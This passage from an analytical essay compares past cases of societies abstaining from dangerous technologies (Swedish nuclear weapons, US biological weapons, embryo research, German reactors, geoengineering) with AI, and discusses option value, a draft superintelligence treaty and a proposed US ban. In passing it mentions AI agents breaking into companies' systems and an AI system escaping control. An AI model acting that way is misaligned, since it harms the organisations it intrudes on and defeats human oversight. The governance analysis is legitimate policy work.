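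Sweden's parliament never decided to build nuclear weapons. In 1958 it postponed the choice, keeping the option open, and allowed only "protection research", meaning research on how to withstand a nuclear attack. Jonter found that FOA, the defence research institute, went beyond this limit a few times, for instance in 1960, when it commissioned detailed plans and cost estimates for making plutonium.

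From 1960, the United States also had a policy of working against a Swedish bomb. It sold enriched uranium so cheaply that Swedish reactors had little reason to run on Swedish uranium, and the American fuel came with American inspectors. Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, denied that the price had a political purpose. Whatever the motive, the United States could affect Sweden's choice because it made something Sweden wanted, which supports the case for taking part.

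In 1966 the Swedish government refused to fund the next stage of its nuclear weapons plans, and in August 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, attributes the outcome to American pressure, public opposition, stronger international norms and conflict with the goals of civilian nuclear power.

FOA transferred staff and equipment to materials research and had closed its plutonium laboratory by 1972. It later sent its last two grams of plutonium to Uppsala University and poured its heavy water down the drain. The nuclear department's share of FOA's budget fell from 22% to 15% in about three years, and its staff shrank faster. Its new task was to give Swedish diplomats the technical knowledge they needed in disarmament talks. Some of its staff had been advising the delegation in Geneva since the mid-1960s,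 before the weapons work ended.

The most durable result was a way of detecting secret nuclear tests. Governments had argued since the 1950s about whether anyone could reliably tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. A meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973 was inconclusive. According to *The GSE Story* by Rodolfo Console (2025), an Italian seismologist who took part in the later work, two young FOA researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, then decided that only a standing group with a political mandate could settle the question. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up such a group on 22 July 1976. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired it until he died in 1982, and Dahlman succeeded him.

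The group ran three worldwide trials of exchanging seismic data, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Its work laid the foundation for the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which states adopted in 1996. The CTBTO, which runs the system, credits the Swedish institute with the original idea and uses a Swedish-designed detector for the radioactive gases that explosions release (CTBTO, 2008). FOA's successor has continued the seismic measurements that Sweden began in the 1960s and now runs one of the network's stations, at Hagfors (Olsson, 2025, *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors*).

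After it stopped pursuing nuclear weapons, Sweden therefore kept a good deal of influence over rules that depended on technical verification. Verifying a test ban required seismologists and people who understood explosions, and a state laboratory could go on employing both without making a bomb. But Sweden could not make the nuclear powers accept the ban its experts had helped make verifiable. The test-ban treaty has still not entered into force, because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

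### Biological weapons: the American renunciation and the Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons. He added toxins in February 1970, and over the next three years the country destroyed its whole stockpile. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the offensive programme had only just begun to succeed after 25 years of effort, and that research on defences continued. The United States therefore gave up the weapons without leaving the field. It sacrificed fairly little by doing so, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

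An international treaty followed quickly. Britain, which had ended its own offensive work in the 1950s, had already drafted one that would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a weaker text, which left complaints to the Security Council, where each had a veto. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it provided for no inspectors.

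The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its own biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to build a larger programme, based on the new techniques of genetic engineering, to about the time Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind the West, helped prompt the decision by presenting genetic engineering as a military necessity to get support for it.

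The main organisation in the Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, passed for a civilian body. When anthrax killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat, although a military biological weapons plant stood just upwind, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Western governments learned that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in October 1989. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of at least 47 laboratories and test sites with more than 40,000 workers, 9,000 of them scientists. Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in 1992, but senior Russian officials have since denied that it was offensive.

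Advocates of taking part could argue that a country with a working offensive programme would have understood better what its rival was doing. The history gives this argument limited support. Western intelligence also knew very little about Soviet biological weapons between the world wars, long before Nixon's renunciation. Much of what the Americans learned about that period came from two German intelligence officers they captured in 1945, who had collected accounts from Soviet prisoners. In both periods the best information came from insiders, but even they knew only part of what was happening, because Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. Zilinskas adds that the Soviet documents are still secret.

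The Biological Weapons Convention more likely failed because it gave no one the right to inspect. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had doubted that inspectors could keep up with a dangerous technology, and this convention had no inspectors at all. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons did not cause that gap, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop its program either.

### Human embryo research: a British licence and an American funding ban

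Britain and the United States, two similar democracies, had to decide what to do about embryo research at about the same time. Britain permitted it under licence, while the United States refused to fund it but did not ban it outright.

British scientists did the work that led to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in July 1978, seven years after the Medical Research Council declined to fund the scientists. The government later asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules. In 1984 the committee recommended letting scientists study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new public authority.

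In February 1985, British MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped research on human embryos, but the bill ran out of time. Five years later they voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has licensed and inspected clinics and laboratories since 1991. Its rules apply to both private and public clinics, and creating or keeping an embryo outside the body without a licence is a crime.

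The United States had reached the 14-day limit first. Federal rules from 1975 barred the health department from funding IVF research until an ethics board had reviewed it, and in 1979 the board found such research acceptable up to 14 days after fertilization. The government then let the board lapse without replacing it, so nobody could approve a grant. Congress dropped the review requirement in 1993, but in 1996 it added a budget clause, the Dickey–Wicker amendment, that bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Congress has renewed the clause every year since.

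American scientists kept their expertise. In 1998 James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells. He used money from a company, Geron, and kept the work separate from his federally funded research. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research.

The federal government did lose a means of control, because it can attach conditions to the research it funds. It had recently done so with recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how, in June 1976, the National Institutes of Health imposed safety guidelines on the researchers it funded. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, was not satisfied and set up a citizens' board, which met twice a week through the autumn. In February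 1977 the city council passed an ordinance covering all such work in the city. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

Congress provided neither the grants nor a law like Cambridge's for embryos. A 1992 act requires fertility clinics to report their success rates, but it lets each state decide whether to certify embryo laboratories.

The difference affected how each country handled a new treatment that puts material from a second woman's egg into an embryo or egg. Between 1996 and 2001 a private clinic in New Jersey used one version, and 17 babies were born before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stepped in. A later survey of the parents found no pattern of ill health, so nobody can say that lighter oversight harmed these children, but no regulator had approved the procedure beforehand. In Britain, where the aim was to prevent inherited disease of the mitochondria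 (the parts of a cell that supply its energy), the authority held several scientific reviews. Parliament voted in 2015 to allow the treatment, and the first licence followed in 2017. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born. In late 2015 Congress barred the FDA from considering applications of this kind. In 2016 a New York doctor announced a birth after transferring the embryo to the mother in Mexico.

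Of the five cases, this one most strongly supports the claim that refusing to fund a technology can weaken control over it. But Britain's advantage came more from a licensing law that covered everybody than from public funding. Congress could have passed a similar law and still refused to fund the technology.

### Nuclear power: Germany after its last reactors

Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, then extended its power reactors' lives in 2010, when they supplied about 22% of the country's electricity. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, it closed eight of its 17 reactors at once and set dates for closing the rest. It closed the last three on 15 April 2023.

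A country that closes its reactors still needs people who understand them. Germany must dismantle its closed plants and store their waste, for which it has no permanent site. In 2017 the operators paid about €24 billion into a public fund to cover the storage. In August 2020 the federal government adopted a plan to keep and train specialists in nuclear safety, partly so that it could still assess reactors in neighbouring countries. GRS, a non-profit company owned jointly by the federal government, two states and the technical inspection associations, employs several hundred people and analyses reactors in Germany and abroad.

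Germany lost the skill of building reactors sooner. Siemens, which had built most of the German plants, announced its withdrawal from nuclear power in September 2011. The safety experts have so far been able to draw on colleagues who ran German reactors, many of whom are now dismantling them. It will become clear whether the plan works only when those people retire and Germany has to train their successors on simulators and in other countries' plants.

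Germany also had mixed success in influencing its neighbours before the closures. In 2012 inspectors found thousands of small flaws in the steel vessels of two Belgian reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2, which is about 60 kilometres from the German city of Aachen. In April 2016 the German environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, asked Belgium to shut both reactors down while experts investigated further. Belgium's regulator refused. That December the two governments agreed to create a joint commission on nuclear safety, and in 2017 the Aachen region handed out iodine tablets to its residents. Belgium closed the reactors in 2022 and 2023, but under its own phase-out law, which it has since repealed.

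Germany was running eight reactors when Belgium refused its request. Its expertise gave it no veto even then, so the refusal cannot be a result of the phase-out. Each EU country decides for itself whether to run reactors, and others can comment through joint commissions and the EU's safety reviews, in which Germany still takes part. In 2022, when it still had three reactors, Germany also failed to stop the EU from counting some nuclear investment as environmentally sustainable.

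Germany has kept one form of influence, its nuclear fuel industry, but has found it hard to use. The phase-out did not cover a factory in Lingen that makes reactor fuel or an enrichment plant in Gronau. German factories were therefore supplying Belgian reactors that the German government wanted to close, and the government concluded that it had no legal grounds to stop the exports.

Too little time has passed since Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023 to say whether other countries will listen less to German safety experts as the experts' practical experience becomes dated. Any loss of influence may be gradual and hard to separate from the effects of renewed interest in nuclear power among Germany's neighbours.

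### Solar geoengineering: refusing before anyone has begun

No country has given up solar geoengineering, because none has used it on a large scale. The best-known method would spread fine particles in the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight. It might cool the planet within a year or so, at a modest cost compared with cutting emissions. But it would leave the carbon dioxide in place, it could change rainfall, and if a country stopped suddenly after decades, the warming it had masked would return quickly.

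In January 2022 a group of scholars including the political scientist Frank Biermann proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments would promise not to fund its development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it, or deploy it, even if somebody else had developed it. They would also oppose treating it as a policy option in international bodies. The proposal would not restrict ordinary climate research. Its supporters argue that no existing institution could fairly decide on the world's temperature, that poorer countries would bear risks others had chosen, and that the prospect of a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Hundreds of academics have signed in support, and African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement in 2023.

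Supporters of public research on solar geoengineering argue that someone may try it anyway, and that without research governments will face a crisis, or another country's unilateral deployment, not knowing what the technology would do. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended that the government spend between $100 million and $200 million over five years on a research programme with strict rules, and said this should not displace work on cutting emissions. More than 60 scientists made a similar argument for research in an open letter in 2023.

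Opponents have already stopped some research on solar geoengineering. Harvard scientists planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected, the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. In 2025, however, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to a programme that includes small outdoor experiments.

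Private companies have entered the field as well. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico and sold "cooling credits". The Mexican government said in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. A better-funded company, Stardust Solutions, whose chief executive used to work for Israel's atomic energy commission, announced $60 million of new investment in October 2025, bringing its total to $75 million, roughly the budget of the whole British programme. It has developed its own particle and hopes to sell its system to governments.

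As in American embryo research, private money has entered a field that public funders have largely avoided. Public reluctance may not have caused the private investment, since Stardust might have raised the money anyway. A well-funded public programme might even have attracted more companies by leading them to expect that governments would one day be customers. The non-use agreement would withhold public money and also bar companies from obtaining patents or running outdoor tests. However, a company could avoid these bans by moving to a country that had not joined.

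No one currently has authority over geoengineering as a whole. Parties to the UN's biodiversity convention agreed in 2010 to discourage large-scale geoengineering, but the decision is not binding and the United States is not a party. In 2024, the UN Environment Assembly failed to agree even on a group of experts.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | What the society gave up | Expertise it kept | Who set the rules afterwards | What it missed |
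|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: Ireland | Nothing; it never had them | Diplomatic skill, no technical base | Ireland set the agenda; the United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting | A say in the treaty's details |
| Nuclear weapons: Sweden | A programme a few years from producing weapons | Seismology and weapons knowledge, moved to disarmament work | The nuclear powers; Swedes led the design of test monitoring | The power to bring a test ban into force |
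| Biological weapons: United States | Its offensive programme and stockpile | Defensive research | The United States and the Soviet Union, after a British draft | The scale of the Soviet programme, until 1989 |
| Embryo research: United States | Federal funding | Strong private and state-funded science | In Britain, a licensing authority; in the United States, mostly clinics and states | Control over what private clinics tried |
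| Nuclear power: Germany | Its power reactors | Safety analysis, dismantling, fuel production | Each neighbour, within EU safety rules | Too early to tell; it had no veto before |
| Solar geoengineering | Nothing yet; a non-use agreement is under debate | Climate modelling and small public programmes | No one with worldwide authority | Possibly the chance to direct private development |

### How far the cases support a general claim

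Five cases chosen because they are well known cannot show how often a society loses influence by giving up a dangerous technology. Some societies may have done so without much consequence, and historians have had less reason to write about them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the scholars who draw these lessons worry about such inferences. A single case is a sample of one, and studying several technologies helps with that problem. But it does not show what would have happened if a society had chosen differently. Nobody knows whether Sweden would have had more influence over the test ban if it had built nuclear weapons, or none because other states no longer trusted it.

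Even a few cases can refute a sweeping claim. Stopping does not always deprive a society of expertise and influence, since Sweden went on to chair the group that worked out how to monitor nuclear tests. The United States badly underestimated the Soviet biological programme, which shows that study at home is not always enough to keep a society informed. The cases do support a narrower claim that when a government stops funding a technology without regulating it, the decisions pass to whoever does fund it. The polygraph, or lie detector, had a similar history. A federal court kept its results out of evidence in the 1920s, but by 1983 employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

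In every case somebody else carried on with the technology, which supports the premise that someone will build AI whatever one society does. But it spread further in some cases than in others. Aiken feared that nuclear powers would multiply rapidly, and more than sixty years later there are nine. Restraint by many countries, backed by a treaty, probably helped to keep the number low, though American security guarantees did too.

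AI differs from most of these technologies because private companies and investors pay for most frontier development. Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme, and the Swedish government could end its own, because the state ran and paid for the work. A legislature that only withheld public money from AI would stop very little. Fertility clinics and geoengineering start-ups are closer to AI companies in this respect than weapons laboratories are, but they are far smaller, and no government depends on them for its military strength.

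AI also changes so quickly that expertise is harder to keep after stopping. Sweden spent more than twenty years deciding whether to build the bomb, and Britain took twelve years after the first IVF baby to pass its embryo law. A seismologist's knowledge of how explosions shake the ground stays useful for decades, but AI methods change within months. An institute that relied on what its staff had learned at a developer would therefore need new recruits or new access much sooner. Hatz suggests that the most relevant historical comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

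The hardest difference to allow for is that AI models can be copied. Swedish officials could account for their plutonium to the gram, but no government could account for every copy of a model's weights. Many of the researchers Hatz reviewed therefore recommend controlling AI chips. They acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that nothing in nuclear history is comparable to publishing a finished model. The Soviet biological programme may be the closest precedent for this problem, since it stayed largely hidden for about fifteen years in laboratories that passed as civilian.

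## How to abstain and keep the choice open

In 1958 Sweden's parliament postponed its decision on whether to build nuclear weapons, and for several years afterwards the country could still have chosen either option. A state that abstained from AI would try to keep its choice open in the same way, by refusing to train frontier models but keeping the people, laws and equipment it would need to start training them later. The case for doing so rests on a result in economics about irreversible decisions.

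### Option value and the irreversibility effect

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a government deciding whether to develop a wild area. The usual method is to go ahead if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. Arrow and Fisher showed that this method favours development too much when the damage is permanent and the government expects to learn more later. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but it cannot turn a reservoir back into the same valley. Leaving the valley alone therefore has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, and a government should count it even if it is indifferent to risk.

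The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. He showed that an official who plans only for the average of the possible outcomes will take irreversible steps too often, because the average leaves out the chance to learn and avoid the bad ones.

The result depends on information arriving in time to change the decision. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason to doubt that it will. Early in a technology's life, a society can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are visible, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, whose main concern was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

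Opponents of building can conclude from this that AI is easiest to control now, while a few factories make the advanced chips and a few companies train the frontier models. Advocates can reply that the commission would have learned little more about cars by keeping them off the roads. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting, and advised societies to prefer technologies they could still correct after discovering a mistake and to keep the cost of correction low.

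Some people who build AI now ask for something close to this. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks the case for having the option to stop is much clearer than the case for using it.

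### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a country can build a technology now or wait for one period. Building gains 100 if the technology is safe and loses 200 if it is not, and the country estimates a 0.6 chance that it is safe. On average, building now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.

Waiting reveals whether the technology is safe, and the country then builds only if it is. Because a later benefit counts for a little less, the gain of 100 is worth 90 today, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54. The whole advantage of waiting comes from avoiding the loss of 200.

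Waiting can be better than building even when building has a positive expected value. Under the usual cost–benefit test, building is worthwhile once the chance of safety exceeds about 0.67. But if there is no rival, building immediately is better than waiting only when that chance exceeds about 0.95.

A rival may build while the country waits. If it does, the country loses its opportunity and a further 30 in markets, security or influence. If *q* is the chance that the rival builds, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 54 − *q* × 30. This is better than −20 as long as *q* is below about 0.88, so the country should wait unless the rival is very likely to build.

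An advocate of building would object to the 0.6 chance of safety. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If careful building raises the chance of safety to 0.75, whether the country builds now or later, then building now is worth 25 and waiting, without a rival, is worth 67.5. The threshold for *q* falls to about 0.44.

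An advocate of abstaining would object that a loss of 30 is too high, because a country that has kept its experts can test the rival's product, defend against it and help write the rules for it. If that cuts the loss to 10, the threshold rises again, to about 0.55. But if the country lets its skills lapse while it waits and can no longer build with the better odds, its loss stays at 30 and the threshold drops to about 0.35.

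| Chance of safety if built now | Chance of safety if built later | Loss if the rival builds first | Waiting wins while the rival's chance of building is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.35 |

Two people can accept this arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions, because nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI. The example's assumptions also matter a great deal.

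One assumption is that the waiting country loses only 30 if a rival's technology proves unsafe. But an AI system that escaped control would not be confined to one country. If the waiting country also loses 200 when the rival's technology proves unsafe, the first threshold falls from 0.88 to about 0.49. This strengthens the case for building first, but only if building first stops the rival. If the rival builds anyway, building first adds a second source of danger.

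Another assumption is that waiting always settles the question. Suppose instead that it might not, and that the country would then build on the same odds as before. In the second row of the table, with a rival that has a 0.3 chance of building, waiting is then better only if the chance of getting the answer is above about 0.58. Amodei makes this objection to the pause that some researchers proposed in 2023. He asks what anyone would have done with the time, since the models of that period were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. He thinks today's models are a "gold mine" for such research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On his account, waiting has become more valuable because companies kept building. An opponent can accept that and still argue that researchers now have the models to study.

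The discount of 0.9 represents the benefits people miss during the delay. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today, many of whom would die waiting for the medicine that a safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might bring. Bostrom concludes that a delay of more than a few years is seldom worth it for them, even if the risk from AI starts very high, because the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. He assumes that a living person has a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that some other catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year. On those figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects that to be easy for some years, though perhaps not for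 decades.

### Bill Joy's case for relinquishment

A society that waits can still develop a technology later, but Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted humanity to give some technologies up. In Wired (2000), he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines, were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. They might copy themselves, so one accident could spread without limit. Companies rather than military laboratories were developing them, for profit. A person might do enormous harm with knowledge alone, without the uranium or huge plants that a nuclear bomb requires. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

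Joy used the history of the Manhattan Project to argue that people who start building find it hard to stop. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, and soon after Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists felt that perhaps the work should end. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the United Nations, which was about to be founded, ought to know about atomic weapons. Joy thought the work more likely continued because of momentum, with the first test so close. If so, a country can lose the choice to stop well before it has a finished product, because the people who would have to stop have put so much into it.

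His best precedent was the American renunciation of biological weapons. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check for commercial technologies. He wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report those who broke it.

The philosopher Max More replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that Joy's thoughts on relinquishment were unrealistic, and accused him of ignoring people who had studied the subject for years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had prompted Joy's worries, argued that only a totalitarian state could enforce a broad ban, and that the work would go underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise, though he accepted narrow bans, such as one on machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, thought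 both Joy and his critics had overlooked society's influence on technology. Public opposition had already slowed nuclear power and genetically modified food, both of which had once seemed unstoppable.

Joy expected molecular "assemblers", tiny machines that could build almost anything, within about 20 years. They have not appeared, though his guess that intelligent machines might be possible by 2030 has held up much better. A worldwide ban on nanotechnology in 2000 would have stopped a good deal of useful research to prevent a danger that did not arrive. The mistake about assemblers is a reason to prefer abstention to relinquishment, because a society that stops studying a technology will not find out whether it was right to fear it.

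### The 2025 draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American organisation that published Barnett's paper, has worked out in detail how a large group of countries might stop developing the technology together while continuing to study it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which Barnett co-wrote, sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles modelled partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, so the treaty would restrict the steps that lead towards it.

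The main limit applies to the computation used in training.

| Computation used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list |
| Less than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

The ban starts at a hundredth of California's threshold and would have stopped the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

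Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Even if algorithms improved only at the slow end of the range that Barnett cites, a training run at the legal limit four years from now would produce a model that would take about 80 times that much computation to train today. The treaty would therefore ban research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

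Verification would start with the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to move their chips to a declared and monitored site. They would still own the chips and could keep running existing models on them. Smaller owners could do little harm, because even 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited amount of training computation. At the monitored sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work that owners declared. They could also slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster links than running a finished model.

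Inspectors would also monitor people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. A government suspected of cheating would have 24 hours to admit an inspection team.

The plan has weak points, some of which it acknowledges. Data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be very hard to find, and smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those in countries that never joined. The treaty forbids members from retaliating, but a non-member would have made no such promise, and Carlsmith warns that relying on force raises the risk of war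 between great powers.

One of the treaty's assumptions is also out of date. The treaty focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could automate a substantial part of that research, governments would also have to control how models are used, which is far more intrusive. Recursive self-improvement has since begun, so a treaty signed now would have to control what people do with the models they already have. Part of the option that the 2025 draft sought to preserve is therefore already gone.

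How open the treaty keeps the choice depends on whether members act together or alone. Together, they could relax the limits once safety research had a record of several years' success, but the United States and China would each have a veto. A single member could leave on 12 months' notice, but only after surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues make leaving difficult on purpose, because one departure could restart the race. Carlsmith objects to setting a very high standard for lifting any such regime, since every year of delay carries its own risks.

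The draft protects expertise in several ways. The treaty's technical body could exempt safety tests from the training limits. It would also examine the medium-sized models that developers still trained, to see how much ability a given amount of computation now yields, and lead research on better verification methods. For scientists who lost their jobs to the ban, the authors point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

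But the treaty also forbids anyone to teach or publish the prohibited research. Over a generation, fewer people would be able to recognise a forbidden method, for the reason MacKenzie and Spinardi gave about bomb designers. That would make cheating harder, but also harder to detect. The list of approved methods helps, because an inspector can notice that a technique isn't on it without knowing how to invent that technique.

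### Whether somebody will build it anyway

Amodei opposes a halt because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what rivals do, so proof that a treaty could work would not be enough to persuade him.

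Scher and colleagues agree with him about acting alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. According to Fudan University, an Anthropic report extends the point to companies and concludes that a useful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

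Writers disagree about whether rivals' behaviour is fixed. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues would supply chips only to countries that accept monitoring, which would give a reluctant government a reason to join. They think leaders who understood the danger would accept such a deal, but concede that in 2025 the leaders of the United States and China were not worried enough.

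A rival's decision also depends on what it expects others to do. Carlsmith gives an example of two countries racing to superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country wins, 60% if its competitor wins, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its competitor to rush has good reason to rush too. But a country that expects its competitor to hold back would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction by rushing, and may well decide that winning is not worth that. It is stable for both countries to rush or for both to hold back, and a government that announces that its rival will never cooperate helps to bring about the worse outcome, in which both rush. In the earlier example, the rival may therefore become less likely to build if the country chooses to wait.

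Carlsmith accepts that this reasoning fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, because that government will rush whatever the others do. Even then, a pause in one country might have some effect. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, a pause in one country may gain more than six months.

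Amodei's plan for pacing ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He welcomes the steps the White House took in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Scher and colleagues had listed hotlines among the things governments could do at once. But each government would still need to check that the other was keeping to an agreed speed, which would take many of the same inspections as checking a halt. If a halt is impossible because nobody could verify it, an international speed limit is doubtful for the same reason.

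On 10 August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause development and reminding them of their own promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Meta had said in 2025 that it would stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that it could not reduce, and OpenAI had made a similar promise. Sanders argued that it was time to keep these promises, citing the agents that had broken into other companies' systems and the first use of AI to create new viruses. He warned that the Senate would act if the companies did not.

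The promises left each company to judge whether its own safeguards were good enough. OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the word its promise uses, but the promise applies only until strong safeguards are in place. A company can therefore keep the right to pause for years without ever concluding that it must.

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the demand into a bill. It would pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years. It would also make international agreements against superintelligence an aim of American policy. Employees of several AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*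 (2026).

The bill is closer to abstention than to Joy's relinquishment, because the department would monitor frontier systems and take advice from a board of AI experts. Even its permanent ban is easier to reverse than a dangerous model would be, since a later Congress could repeal it. The timing of the pause and the definition of superintelligence are harder to defend. The pause would begin in the United States before other countries had agreed to anything, so the estimate of six months applies to it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than the draft treaty's, and the companies' lawyers could argue for a long time over whether today's models have passed it.

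### What an abstaining state must keep

A state that refuses to build frontier AI, and wants to be able to reverse or enforce that decision, would need at least the following.

- Researchers who understand how developers train models, with the freedom to run their own experiments. The state has to keep recruiting them, because their knowledge goes out of date within months.
- Paid work for people who leave frontier development, so that they do not take their skills to a country that is still building.
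- Enough computing power to test the strongest models thoroughly, and to train smaller ones for safety research.
- A right in law to examine models that other organisations train. Britain's experience in September 2026 showed how quickly voluntary access can lapse.
- Copies of the best open-weight models, which no foreign government can withdraw.
- A register of large chip clusters and their owners. Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking chips now, before any treaty exists.
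- Inspectors who have practised. Pilot inspections at home would show which methods of verification work while mistakes are still cheap.
- Legal power to stop a training run, and published conditions for allowing one. Without such conditions a pause tends to end when the politics change, whatever the evidence shows.
- Something that the building countries want, such as a link in the chip supply chain or test results they trust, to earn a place where they negotiate the rules.
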